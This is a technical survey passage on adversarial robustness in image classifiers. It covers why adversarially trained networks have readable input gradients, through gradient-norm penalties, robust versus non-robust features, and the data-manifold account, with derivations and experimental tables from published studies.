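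The argument starts from linear regression, where the connection was already known and is exact. If the error is the absolute difference between a target and *w* · *x*, an attacker with l-infinity budget *ε* can always increase it by exactly *ε* ‖*w*‖₁. Adversarial training is then ordinary training with an l1 penalty on *w*, added outside the loss for any *ε*.

For a network, the Jacobian *J* takes the place of *w*. It is the matrix of derivatives of every score with respect to every pixel. A small perturbation *δ* changes the scores by *Jδ*. The operator norm of *J* is the largest change that a perturbation of size one can produce, and it equals the largest singular value of *J* when the perturbation and the change are both measured in the l2 norm. The power iteration that Tsuzuku and colleagues applied to single layers also works on *J*. A PGD attack performs nearly the same computation,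 since each step of either method makes one forward and one backward pass through the network.

Roth and colleagues prove that the two computations coincide, and with them adversarial training and a penalty on the operator norm, under these conditions:

- The budget is so small that every allowed perturbation stays within one linear piece of the ReLU network.
- The attack's step size tends to infinity, so each step keeps only the current gradient direction.
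- The attacker maximises the distance between the scores of the original and the perturbed image, measured in the l1, l2 or l-infinity norm.
- The perturbation's size is also an l1, l2 or l-infinity norm.

The third condition excludes standard adversarial training, in which the attacker maximises the cross-entropy. The backward pass then starts from the predicted probabilities minus the one-hot label, which need not lead to the steepest direction. The theorem equates the attack with the output of power iteration, which may be smaller than the true operator norm, and for several combinations of norms no efficient method can compute the true value.

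The experiments suggest that the result is useful well beyond these conditions. Roth and colleagues trained seven-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and computed all the singular values of the Jacobian at 200 test images and their adversarial versions. Adversarial training and a direct penalty on the largest singular value at each training image both lowered the singular values markedly, and they produced equally robust networks. A penalty on the norms of the individual layers, set to give the same accuracy on unperturbed images, left the singular values almost as large as in ordinary training and added little robustness. The adversarial perturbations also pointed mostly along the directions with the largest singular values.

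This contrast fits what Liang and Huang found about layer norms. A layer's norm limits the network's slope everywhere, including regions with no images, whereas adversarial training acts around the images. Roth and colleagues confirmed this by measuring how far an input can move before ReLUs switch on or off. Adversarial training enlarged the linear pieces around test images but had no effect around random points. They also found that an adversarially trained network's Jacobian approximated the network well for perturbations up to the full training budget. The linear approximation is therefore much better at the end of adversarial training than at the start.

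*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) uses this idea to avoid the attack. The method estimates the few input directions to which the scores are most sensitive and penalises the network's response to a change of size *ε* along them. This avoids the repeated gradient calculations that make up nearly all the extra computation in adversarial training.

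### Gradient norms on ImageNet

*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) has the clearest measurements on large networks. They computed the l1 norm of the cross-entropy gradient for published networks at 10,000 unperturbed ImageNet images. Swin-B and Swin-L are vision transformers of two sizes, and the AutoAttack budget is 4/255.

| Network | Training | Correct, unperturbed (%) | Correct under AutoAttack (%) | Mean l1 norm of the loss gradient |
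|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ordinary | 76.4 | 0.0 | 3,013 |
| ResNet-50 | adversarial | 64.0 | 35.0 | 57 |
| Swin-B | ordinary | 84.8 | 0.0 | 3,892 |
| Swin-B | adversarial | 76.9 | 56.2 | 37 |
| Swin-L | ordinary | 86.1 | 0.0 | 2,408 |
| Swin-L | adversarial | 78.5 | 59.6 | 34 |

Adversarial training reduced the norm by a factor of 53 in ResNet-50, 104 in Swin-B and 71 in Swin-L. If these gradients refer to pixel values between 0 and 1, multiplying them by the budget gives the first-order estimate of how much an attack raises the loss. For the adversarially trained ResNet-50 the estimate is 0.9, and for Swin-B it is 0.6. For the ordinary ResNet-50 it is 47, although a network that guesses evenly among the thousand classes has a loss of only 6.9. (If the gradients refer to the rescaled pixels that ImageNet networks normally receive, all these estimates should be about 4.4 times as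 large.)

The same pattern appears within a single network. For the adversarially trained ResNet-50, the mean norm was 12 at images the network still classified correctly after a ten-step PGD attack, and 87 at the others. The second group includes images the network misclassified before any attack, so part of this difference comes from ordinary errors.

### Short score gradients or high confidence?

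High confidence is enough to make a loss gradient short, as the formula from Croce and Hein shows. For two classes, the gradient's length is

(1 − *p*) × the length of the margin's gradient,

where *p* is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. With more classes, the margin's gradient becomes an average over the wrong classes, weighted by their probabilities. Raising *p* from 0.6 to 0.99 makes the loss gradient 40 times as short even if the slopes of the scores stay the same. Only a smaller margin gradient, relative to the margin, makes the image harder to attack.

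Ross and Doshi-Velez saw the effect of confidence in networks trained by defensive distillation. This method divides the scores by a large number, here 50, during training but not afterwards, which makes the network extremely confident. Its loss gradient was often so small that it rounded to zero, so the fast gradient sign method returned the image unchanged. The gradients of the other classes' log-probabilities were many orders of magnitude larger than in the other networks. Attacks that used those gradients, or that were made using another network, succeeded easily.

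The ImageNet data seem to show the same effect. The ordinary ResNet-50 withstood the ten-step PGD attack on 0.25% of the images, about 25 in all. The mean gradient norm at these images was 0.03, a hundred thousand times smaller than the overall mean. AutoAttack, which does not rely on the cross-entropy alone, succeeded on all of them. Their tiny loss gradients were therefore not a sign of robustness and were probably caused by the model's very high confidence.

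Confidence alone cannot explain the main result, however. In the ordinary ResNet-50, the factor 1 − *p* is at most one, so the weighted margin gradient has a mean norm of at least 3,013. The adversarially trained network misclassifies 36% of the images. For these images, the correct class has a probability of at most one half, so 1 − *p* is at least one half. Even if they accounted for all of the network's mean loss gradient of 57, their weighted margin gradients would have a mean norm of at most 57 × 2 / 0.36, or about 316, which is about a tenth of the ordinary network's figure. For Swin-B, the same calculation shows that the ordinary network's mean norm is at least 12 times as large. These calculations compare all images in the ordinary network with only the misclassified images in the adversarially trained one, but the differences are too large to be due to confidence alone.

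The singular values that Roth and colleagues measured support the same conclusion. They come from the last hidden layer, before the scores and probabilities, so confidence does not affect them. But they also exclude the final layer's weights, which could in principle offset some of the reduction.

Shorter score gradients alone are not enough to make a network robust. Finlay and Oberman note that a high temperature shrinks the gradients and also the margin, which is the gap the attacker has to close. For the large ImageNet networks, the independent evidence that the gradients became shorter relative to the margins is the accuracy under AutoAttack, which rose from zero to between 35% and 60%.

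The distinction also matters for the choice of attack in training. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, point out that a perturbation can raise the cross-entropy considerably without changing the order of the classes. They instead look for the direction that changes the predicted probabilities as a whole fastest. This direction depends on the Fisher information matrix, which for these classifiers is the covariance of the score gradients when classes are drawn according to their predicted probabilities. Adding the same function to all the scores changes their gradients but not this covariance, so the matrix avoids one ambiguity of score gradients. It still contains the confidence factor, because with two classes it is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*) and vanishes as the network becomes certain.

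### What the penalty does not determine

The first-order penalty depends only on the gradient's norm. Shuffling the 3,072 derivatives of a CIFAR-10 gradient leaves its l1 and l2 norms unchanged but turns any picture of the object into noise. The derivation therefore doesn't explain why people recognise objects in the gradients of robust networks.

Under l-infinity attacks, the penalty favours sparse gradients, because an l1 penalty tends to set many small values to zero, as it did with the second pixel in Feng and Paudice's example. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) extends this to networks by relating adversarial training to a penalty on the average l1 norm of the gradient over the data, plus a measure of the function's complexity. It uses this relation to explain why the gradient pictures of robust networks have few bright pixels.

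Sparsity limits how many pixels matter, but not which ones. In the two-pixel example, that depended on the data, because one pixel's value was small enough for the attacker to erase. Explaining the gradient's direction for photographs likewise has to start with the patterns in the images and how easily an attacker can erase or reverse them.

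## Robust features and gradients that people can read

The input gradient of an ordinary classifier looks like noise when displayed as a picture, while that of an adversarially trained classifier shows edges and parts of the object. The robust-features account attributes this difference, which the gradient penalty does not explain, to the image patterns that each classifier relies on.

### Pictures of the loss gradient

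Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which merges some of ImageNet's classes into a few broad ones such as "dog" and "insect". They computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of each test image. For the colour photographs, they clipped gradient values to within three standard deviations of the mean and rescaled them to the brightness range, with no other processing. The adversarially trained networks' gradients followed edges and other features that people notice, while the ordinary networks' gradients had no coherent pattern.

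They then used PGD to follow the gradient from a test image and increase the loss, with a much larger perturbation budget than in training. The CIFAR-10 network was trained against l2 perturbations of up to 0.314, and the images were made with perturbations of up to 4.7. For Restricted ImageNet, the limits were 1 and 40. The result looked like a noisy copy of the original with an ordinary network, but often like a member of another class with a robust one. Blending the robust network's result with the original gave plausible intermediate images.

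This is also evidence against gradient masking, since following a misleading gradient would be unlikely to produce a convincing picture of another class. But Tsipras and colleagues judged the pictures by eye and did not score how readable the gradients were. They call these experiments exploratory.

### Following the gradient to a chosen class

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, turned the observation into a way of making images. They trained ResNet-50 networks against l2 perturbations of up to 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and up to 3 on ImageNet. To make a picture of a given class, they

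1. fitted a Gaussian distribution to the pixel values of that class's training images and drew a random starting image from it,
2. computed the gradient of the loss for the wanted class with respect to the pixels,
3. moved the image a fixed distance in the direction that lowers this loss, and
4. repeated steps 2 and 3 sixty times, keeping the image within a set l2 distance of its starting point.

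That distance was 30 for CIFAR-10 and 40 for ImageNet. A perturbation of size 40, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture, changes each value by about a tenth of its range. The training perturbations, spread the same way, change each value by only two brightness steps. The gradients therefore remain informative at more than ten times the distance used in training.

The images were recognisable, but the two standard measures of quality gave conflicting results. The Inception Score rises when a separate classifier gives the generated images confident and varied labels. On ImageNet the robust classifier's images scored 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time, and 332 for real photographs. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower values are better. The robust classifier scored 36.0, much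 worse than BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues point out that their images are in effect adversarial examples. Such examples often fool other networks too, including the one used to compute the Inception Score, so the Fréchet Inception Distance is more believable here.

### Matching an image's representation

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, looked one layer below the class scores. An image's representation is the list of activations in the last hidden layer, *R*(*x*), from which the network computes its scores. They took a source image *x*₁ and a target image *x*₂ and changed the source by gradient descent to minimise

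‖*R*(*x*₁ + *δ*) − *R*(*x*₂)‖₂.

When a source image was altered until its representation in an ordinary network matched that of a target image, it still looked like the source. With a network trained against l2 perturbations of up to 3, the altered image came to resemble the target. This happened even when the target's class was absent from the training data, and when the source was random noise.

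Engstrom and colleagues also limited the size of *δ* and measured how close the representations could get. A small change to the source was enough for a close match in the ordinary network, but in the robust network the match stayed poor until the limit was far above the training budget. Two images with nearly the same robust representation therefore tend to look alike, which is not true of ordinary representations.

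Maximising a single activation gave similar results. In the robust network, it added the same recognisable pattern, such as stripes, to many different starting images, whereas in the ordinary network it usually produced patterns that people could not interpret.

### The same effect without adversarial training

All these networks had trained on adversarial examples, so the readable gradients might have been a by-product of that method. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested this with randomised smoothing. Their ResNet-50 had trained on ImageNet pictures with added Gaussian noise and had never seen an adversarial example. They changed each image to raise the target class's score, averaged over noisy copies:

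maximise over ‖*x* − *x*₀‖₂ ≤ 40 the average of *z*ₜ(*x* + noise),

where *x*₀ is the original image and *z*ₜ the score of the target class. For each step they averaged the score gradients at 20 noisy copies.

The results resembled the target class, as did those from an adversarially trained network with the same limit of 40. An ordinary network produced only a grainy version of the original. With a noise standard deviation of 1, the procedure tended to produce one coherent object, while with 0.25 it scattered parts of the object across the picture. Even the better images often lacked overall coherence, such as a synthesised solar dish that consisted of several overlapping dishes.

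Adversarial training is therefore not necessary for readable gradients. It is harder to say whether robustness itself causes them, because averaging gradients over noisy copies of an image removes some pixel noise regardless of what the network has learned. Kaur and colleagues describe the root cause as unclear.

### Uses of robust gradients

Santurkar and colleagues used their procedure to fill in missing parts of photographs, turn horses into zebras and convert sketches into realistic pictures. They also used it to enlarge small images, where its signal-to-noise ratio was slightly higher than that of bicubic interpolation, a standard method (21.53 decibels against 21.30).

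The same steps can produce a counterfactual explanation, an altered image that shows what would have to change for the classifier to give a different answer. An ordinary classifier changes its answer after an invisible perturbation, so a person can learn nothing from the altered image. With a robust classifier the change is visible, and a person can judge whether it affects the object or something irrelevant.

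Robust gradients can also guide image generators. A diffusion model creates a picture by removing noise in many small steps, and a classifier can steer it by adding its gradient for the desired class at each step. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) proposes using an adversarially trained classifier for this and reports better pictures than with an ordinary classifier. In *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis*, Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues (2021) trained a separate generator to turn robust representations back into images, and used it to remove noise and detect anomalies.

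Style transfer repaints a photograph in the style of another picture by matching activations in a network's layers. It had long worked well with VGG, an older network design, and badly with ordinary ResNets. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, measured how far a small perturbation could move each layer's output, relative to the usual distance between that layer's outputs for two images. VGG's first few layers were almost as robust as those of an adversarially trained ResNet. Style transfer worked with VGG's early layers but failed with its later, less robust ones. In the robust ResNet, even the last layer gave usable results. A layer's usefulness for style transfer may therefore depend on that layer's own robustness, even if the network's predictions are fragile.

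### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues explain the difference between ordinary and robust classifiers with a model simple enough to solve. The correct class *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals *y* in 95% of cases and −*y* in the rest. Each of *d* further features equals *ηy* plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation one, where *η* is small.

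With *d* = 10,000 and *η* = 0.04, a single weak feature has the correct sign only 51.6% of the time. But averaging all 10,000 reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.01, so the average has the correct sign 99.997% of the time. Training only for accuracy therefore favors using the weak features.

An attacker who can change every feature by 0.08 shifts the average from 0.04 to −0.04 when *y* is +1. The average now has the wrong sign 99.997% of the time. The first feature falls from 1 to 0.92 and keeps its sign, so a classifier that uses only that feature is still right 95% of the time.

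Adversarial training finds this second classifier. Tsipras and colleagues prove it for a linear classifier with weights *w* and the hinge loss, which is zero once the margin exceeds one and rises in a straight line below that. Under attack, the loss is

max(0, 1 − *y* (*w* · *x*) + *ε* ‖*w*‖₁),

plus a small penalty on the l2 length of the weights. A positive weight *w*ᵢ on a weak feature changes the loss in three ways:

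- It adds 0.04 × *w*ᵢ to the margin on average.
- It allows the attacker to subtract 0.08 × *w*ᵢ from the margin.
- It adds noise to the margin, which cannot lower the average of a convex loss.

The best weight for each weak feature is therefore zero. A weight *w*₁ on the first feature adds 0.9 × *w*₁ on average, and the attack can subtract only 0.08 × *w*₁, so the classifier keeps that feature. As a rough rule, a feature is worth keeping only if its average agreement with the class exceeds the attack budget. Dropping the weak features lowers accuracy on unperturbed inputs from almost 100% to 95%.

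If both classifiers' weights have an l2 norm of 1, the robust classifier's weights are (1, 0, 0, …). These weights are also the gradient of its score, so the gradient has an l1 norm of 1. The ordinary classifier puts at least half of its squared l2 norm on the weak features, which gives its gradient an l1 norm of at least 71. Robust training has concentrated the gradient on the one feature that the attacker cannot reverse.

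All the weak features get equal weights in the model, so it does not by itself produce a noisy picture. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that noise could come from chance correlations in a finite training set, where even a pixel unrelated to the class will agree with it slightly more or less than half the time. Ordinary training gives weight to these correlations, whose signs follow no pattern, and a threshold set by the attack budget removes them.

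They checked the threshold on a linear classifier that separates handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels barely correlated with the digit, while adversarial training with an l-infinity budget of 0.2 gave weight only to pixels above a certain correlation. Ordinary training restricted to a few of the most strongly correlated pixels produced a classifier even more robust than the adversarially trained one, so in this case choosing the right features was enough to make the classifier robust.

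### Training sets with only one kind of feature

Nobody can list the features of photographs in this way, so Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, used trained networks to separate them. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. A feature is useful if the average of *y f*(*x*) is positive, and robustly useful if that average stays positive after the worst allowed perturbation of each image. A useful feature that is not robustly useful is called non-robust.

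Their first experiment removed non-robust features from CIFAR-10. They used a network trained against l2 perturbations of up to 0.5. For each training image, they chose another image at random and changed it by gradient descent until the network's representation of it matched that of the training image. They then gave the changed image the training image's label. The features that the robust network uses then predict the label, while anything left over from the random starting image should not. As a control, they built another training set the same way from an ordinary network. They trained new networks on each set by ordinary training and tested them on the original test images.

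| Training set and method | Correct, unperturbed (%) | Correct under attack, l2 0.25 (%) | Correct under attack, l2 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.8 | 82.5 | 70.9 |
| Robust features, ordinary training | 85.4 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| Control set, ordinary training | 87.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Ordinary training on the robust set, without any attacks, produced a fairly robust network. Attacks of up to 2,500 steps changed the result by at most two percentage points. Changing only the training images can therefore make an otherwise fragile network partly robust. However, the network was less robust than an adversarially trained one, so much of the robustness did not carry over.

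The second experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough for accurate classification:

1. Train an ordinary network.
2. For each training image, choose a wrong class, either at random or by always taking the next class in the list.
3. Use PGD to find a perturbation of l2 size 0.5 or less that makes the network choose this class.
4. Label the perturbed image with the wrong class.
5. Train a new network on these images alone and test it on the original, correctly labelled test set.

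Nearly every label in the new training set looks wrong to a person. Yet the new network classified 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly when the wrong classes were random and 43.7% when they followed the fixed rule, compared with 10% for guessing. On Restricted ImageNet, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%.

The fixed rule is the stricter test. If every image of a cat carries the label "deer", a network that learns from the visible animal will call cats deer and get almost every test image wrong. The new network gave the shifted answer for only 16.2% of the test images and the correct answer for 43.7%, so it had mostly learned from the perturbations. When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with a robust network instead, the new network gave the shifted answer for 65.5% of images and the correct one for 5.8%, because small perturbations aimed at a robust network contain few predictive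 non-robust features.

The account also explains why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, since networks trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the images with fixed wrong labels. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from these images.

### Objections to the experiments

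Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, asked whether the perturbations also contain traces of robust features. If the labels are random, robust features start out uncorrelated with them, so even a small push towards the target class creates a correlation that a new network can learn. Goh trained a linear classifier using only ten provably robust linear features. With random labels it reached 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set, well above chance, so robust features may explain a substantial part of the 63.3%. With the fixed rule it reached only 6.8%, below chance. The 43.7% result is therefore much stronger evidence for useful non-robust features than the 63.3% result.

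*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) suggested that the new network was copying the old one, which had supplied the labels. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, the team replied that the experiments work across different network designs, so the new network cannot be recovering the old one's weights. It could be copying the old network's features, as they claim it does, but it could then classify new photographs well only if those features were useful.

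*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) poses a more serious challenge by constructing adversarial examples that seem to contain no useful features. Each step of the attack lowers the target network's loss for the wrong class and also lowers the average loss of ten other networks for the correct class. The perturbation should then exploit only weaknesses specific to the target network. The table gives results for l-infinity attacks of size 8/255. Its last two columns describe a new network trained on the perturbed images with the fixed wrong labels.

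| Attack | Fools the target network (%) | Fools a fresh network (%) | New network: correct answer (%) | New network: shifted answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6 | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |

Nakkiran's examples fool the network they target almost every time, but they hardly affect other networks, and a new network trained on them learns nothing about the correct classes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs", blind spots of one particular set of weights. Even with PGD, the new network here gave the shifted answer more often than the correct one, unlike in the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, which used smaller l2 perturbations. So the balance between the two kinds of feature depends on the details of the attack.

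Nakkiran also showed that a network can be fragile even when the data contain no vulnerable direction. The task is to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear rule withstands l-infinity perturbations of up to 0.9. A ResNet was also robust after one pass through the data, but after it was trained to fit 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its answer on almost every test image. Nakkiran attributes this to the large Lipschitz constant needed to fit wrong labels among nearly identical images.

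Ilyas and colleagues accept both results. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, they say they meant to show only that useful non-robust features exist and cause some adversarial examples, not that they cause all of them. The evidence for that narrower claim is good. The claim implies that eliminating overfitting would not be enough to make networks robust, since an accurate network could still use patterns that an attacker can reverse.

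The formal definition of non-robust features remains weak. Nakkiran objects that any robust feature has a non-robust counterpart with the same values on all real images, so every data set has non-robust features by definition. Goh gives a related example, where a useful robust feature and a useless fragile one add up to a "useful, non-robust" feature. Ilyas and colleagues concede the gap in the definition but reply that such mixtures could not have produced their results, because an attack would reverse only the useless part, and a network trained on the perturbed images would then learn to associate the useful part with the wrong class.

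### Which directions survive

The features account and the penalty account are compatible. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the term *ε* ‖*w*‖₁ is *ε* times the dual norm of the score gradient, exactly as in the logistic regression of the penalty account. It penalizes a unit of weight equally on every feature. The features account adds that the benefit of that weight depends on the data, and only features whose benefit exceeds the penalty remain in the gradient.

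Ilyas and colleagues worked out the direction of the score gradient for two Gaussian classes centred at *μ* and −*μ*, with the same covariance matrix Σ. The best classifier's gradient points along Σ⁻¹*μ*. Suppose there are two pixels, with *μ* = (1, 0.2) and variances of 1 and 0.01. The second pixel is the better predictor because its mean is two standard deviations from zero rather than one, but a change of 0.2 erases its signal. The gradient points along (1, 20), 76 degrees away from the line between the two class centres.

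Under l2 attacks, their robust learner finds the same centres but replaces each variance *s* with

*s*/2 + 1/*λ* + √(*s*/*λ* + *s*²/4),

where 1/*λ* is zero without an attack and grows with the budget. If 1/*λ* is 0.1, the variances become 1.19 and 0.14. The gradient is then (0.84, 1.46), only 49 degrees from the line between the centres. Robust training has made the learner treat the fragile pixel as less reliable than it is, and the gradient has turned towards the visible difference between the classes. With more than two pixels, the theorem promises better alignment only in the worst case over the positions of the class centres. It also covers only linear classifiers, whose gradient is the same at every image, whereas the gradients of robust networks follow the edges of the particular object in the picture.

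It is less clear why robust features should look right to people. Engstrom and colleagues argue that people don't react to tiny pixel changes either, so training a network to ignore them makes it more like human vision in this respect and encourages it to use similar features. But a network could ignore the same changes as people and still use different features. An image's average brightness, for example, is robust to small changes. If it predicted the class well enough, a robust classifier could rely on it alone, and the gradient would be a uniform grey.

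Santurkar and colleagues found a similar case when they trained a classifier against l-infinity attacks to tell horses from zebras, then used its gradient to try to turn zebra images into horses. The classifier seemed to have associated horses with blue sky, and the procedure did not produce a plausible horse. The sky is a robust feature that people can see, but it is not part of the animal. Training on the same data against l2 attacks gave convincing horses, so the choice of attack also influences which robust features a network learns.

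A classifier can use robust features and still have a gradient that looks like noise. Adding a ripple of height 0.001 to a score changes almost no decisions, but if the ripple is fine enough, its slope can dominate the gradient. The definition of a robust feature does not exclude such ripples. Nakkiran models an ordinary network's loss gradient as the sum of a part that points along the set of natural images and carries features, and a random part that points away from that set. If robust training mainly suppresses the random part, as Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju argue, the remaining gradient should resemble a change from one natural image to another.

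## Insensitivity off the data manifold

Few of the directions in which a CIFAR-10 image can change lead to another plausible photograph, so a random change to its pixels nearly always looks like static. According to the manifold account, the noise in an ordinary classifier's gradient is the classifier's response to changes in the other directions.

### Directions along and across the data

A manifold is a set that looks flat up close, as the surface of a ball does. The tangent space at a point consists of the directions that run along the manifold there, and for the ball's surface it has two dimensions. Any perturbation is the sum of an on-manifold part, which lies in the tangent space, and an off-manifold part, which is perpendicular to it.

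The set of natural images is clearly thin, though nobody has a formula for it. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) found that 98 fixed directions account for 90% of the variance in CIFAR-10, and 216 account for 95%.

An example with two pixels shows why this matters. Suppose the second pixel is zero in every image, so that the data lie on a line. Images with a positive first pixel belong to one class and images with a negative first pixel to the other. A linear classifier has the score

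*a* *x*₁ + *b* *x*₂,

where *a* is its slope along the line and *b* its slope across it. The score gradient is (*a*, *b*) at every image.

Since *x*₂ is always zero in training, *b* has no effect on the loss, and ordinary training leaves it at its random starting value. An attacker can still use it. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 3, the decision boundary is only 0.32 away from the image (1, 0), and the shortest route there goes 0.1 along the line and 0.3 across it. If *b* were zero, the distance would be 1.

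With training images at 1 and −1, adding the penalty *λ*(*a*² + *b*²) to the logistic loss makes the best *b* zero for any positive *λ*, because shrinking *b* lowers the penalty without changing the logistic loss. Shrinking *a* also lowers the penalty, but it reduces the margins and so raises the logistic loss. The best *a* balances the two effects, and is 1.63 when *λ* is 0.05 and 0.40 when *λ* is 0.5. Adversarial training with an l2 budget *ε* also removes *b*, because the worst-case loss, ln(1 + exp(−*a* + *ε*√(*a*² + *b*²))), is smallest at *b* = 0 for any *a*.

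Melamed and colleagues proved that two-layer ReLU networks remain sensitive to perturbations perpendicular to the data when the data lie in a flat subspace and only the first layer is trained. Each update to a hidden unit's weights is a combination of training images, so the part of the weights perpendicular to the data keeps its random initial value. If half of the units are active and 90% of directions are perpendicular to the data, the part of the score gradient in those directions almost certainly has a length of at least 0.47. When these directions far outnumber the hidden units, a small perturbation along them is enough to change the network's answer. Starting with smaller weights or penalizing large ones makes the network more robust to such perturbations.

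The off-manifold gradient is just as unconstrained when the manifold is curved. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) restates a theorem that Anders and colleagues proved in 2020: a function can be zero everywhere on a manifold and still have almost any gradient perpendicular to it. Adding such a function to a classifier's scores changes no answer on the manifold but can completely change its gradient map. In trained networks, the architecture and the optimiser restrict the off-manifold part of the gradient, and it was highly informative in the 2026 paper's experiments.

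### Adversarial examples closer to real images

Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, measured how far adversarial examples lie from the image manifold. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses and then reconstructs an image, on each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing pictures. They treated the reconstruction as the nearest point on the manifold and used the distance between an image and its reconstruction as the image's distance from the manifold.

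Kim and colleagues found that, on all three data sets, adversarial examples made for adversarially trained networks were closer to the manifold than those made for ordinary networks. Training with stronger attacks brought them closer still. They used l2 attacks because these preserve the direction of the loss gradient. They concluded that adversarial training confines the loss gradient to the manifold, but the evidence is indirect because they measured the altered images rather than the gradients.

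Their explanation builds on Tanay and Griffin's 2016 proposal that an ordinary network's decision boundary tilts towards directions in which the data hardly vary. In the two-pixel example, the boundary with slopes 1 and 3 crosses the data line at only 18 degrees, but with *b* at zero it crosses at a right angle. Kim and colleagues conjectured that adversarial training removes the tilt, and saw this happen in small networks that separate two Gaussian clouds in the plane.

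A direction with little variance may still contain information about the class. In the Gaussian example of Ilyas and colleagues, the low-variance pixel was the better predictor. In such cases robust training gives up useful information, whereas in the pure manifold account the discarded directions contain none. A tilted decision boundary is consistent with both accounts.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether the gradients reflect what a network uses, since some saliency-map methods produce sharp pictures by partly reconstructing the image. They erased the pixels with the largest loss gradients from CIFAR-10 images, retrained a network and measured how much accuracy it lost, then repeated the test with the least important pixels. Stronger adversarial training generally gave gradients that ranked the pixels better, except for the plain loss gradient of l2-trained networks in the second test.

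### Alignment between gradient and image

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, compared the gradient with the image itself. If *x* is the image and *g* the gradient of the predicted class's score, their alignment is

*α*(*x*) = |*x* · *g*| / ‖*g*‖.

This equals the length of the image times the absolute cosine of the angle between image and gradient.

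For a linear two-class classifier without a constant term, the alignment equals the l2 distance to the decision boundary, because that distance is the absolute score divided by the length of the gradient, and the score is *x* · *g*. In the two-pixel example with slopes 1 and 3, the alignment and the distance are both 0.32 at (1, 0). For a given image, the distance is largest when the gradient is parallel to the image.

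The identity does not hold if the classifier has a constant term *t*, because the distance is then |*x* · *g* + *t*| / ‖*g*‖. A version of it holds for ReLU networks without bias terms, since doubling the image doubles every score. For these networks, the first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary equals the alignment computed from the difference between two scores. With bias terms, the estimate can exceed this alignment by up to the constant part of the score difference divided by the length of its gradient.

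Etmann and colleagues tested the relation between alignment and robustness on MNIST and ImageNet networks trained with different strengths of double backpropagation. Median alignment rose with median robustness on ImageNet, while on MNIST it rose and then levelled off. For individual images, alignment and robustness were closely correlated on MNIST but showed no visible correlation on ImageNet. The inner product of an ImageNet image with its normalised gradient had a median close to zero, so gradients pointed away from the image about as often as towards it. The rise in median alignment on ImageNet therefore reflects a wider spread of positive and negative values, and it supports the relation much less strongly than the MNIST result does.

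The measure also depends on how the pixels are encoded. Shifting or normalising the pixel values changes the alignment, and black pixels encoded as zero add nothing to the inner product even if the classifier relies on them being black. Etmann and colleagues mention both problems.

Bigolin Lanfredi, Schroeder and Tasdizen (2020), in *Quantifying the Preferential Direction of the Model Gradient in Adversarial Training*, argue that a good gradient should not resemble the whole image. For example, the lower halves of a 3 and a 5 are alike, so a classifier that separates these digits should respond mainly to the upper half. Bigolin Lanfredi et al. instead compare the loss gradient with the direction from the image to the nearest possible image of the other class, and they train a generator to estimate this direction.

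On 3s and 5s, adversarial training raised the average cosine between the input gradient and this direction from 0.17 to 0.35, while the gradient's cosine with the image rose only from 0.01 to 0.04. The robust gradient is therefore more aligned with a change of class than with the image, though it is still far from parallel to either. A network trained specifically for alignment reached 0.68 but was less robust than the adversarially trained one.

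### The equivalence for small noise

Srinivas and colleagues replaced the comparison with a single image by a comparison with the whole tangent space. They measure how much of a gradient lies off the manifold by the ratio

‖off-manifold part of the gradient‖² / ‖gradient‖².

In the two-pixel example with slopes 1 and 3, this share is 9/10. Their first theorem equates it with a measure of robustness, the average squared change in the output under the off-manifold part of Gaussian noise, divided by the average squared change under all of the noise. The proof has three steps:

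1. For very small noise *u*, the output changes by *g* · *u*, where *g* is the gradient of the output.
2. If *u* has standard deviation *σ* in every direction, the average of (*g* · *u*)² is *σ*² times the squared length of *g*. With only the off-manifold part of the noise, the same calculation gives *σ*² times the squared length of the off-manifold part of *g*.
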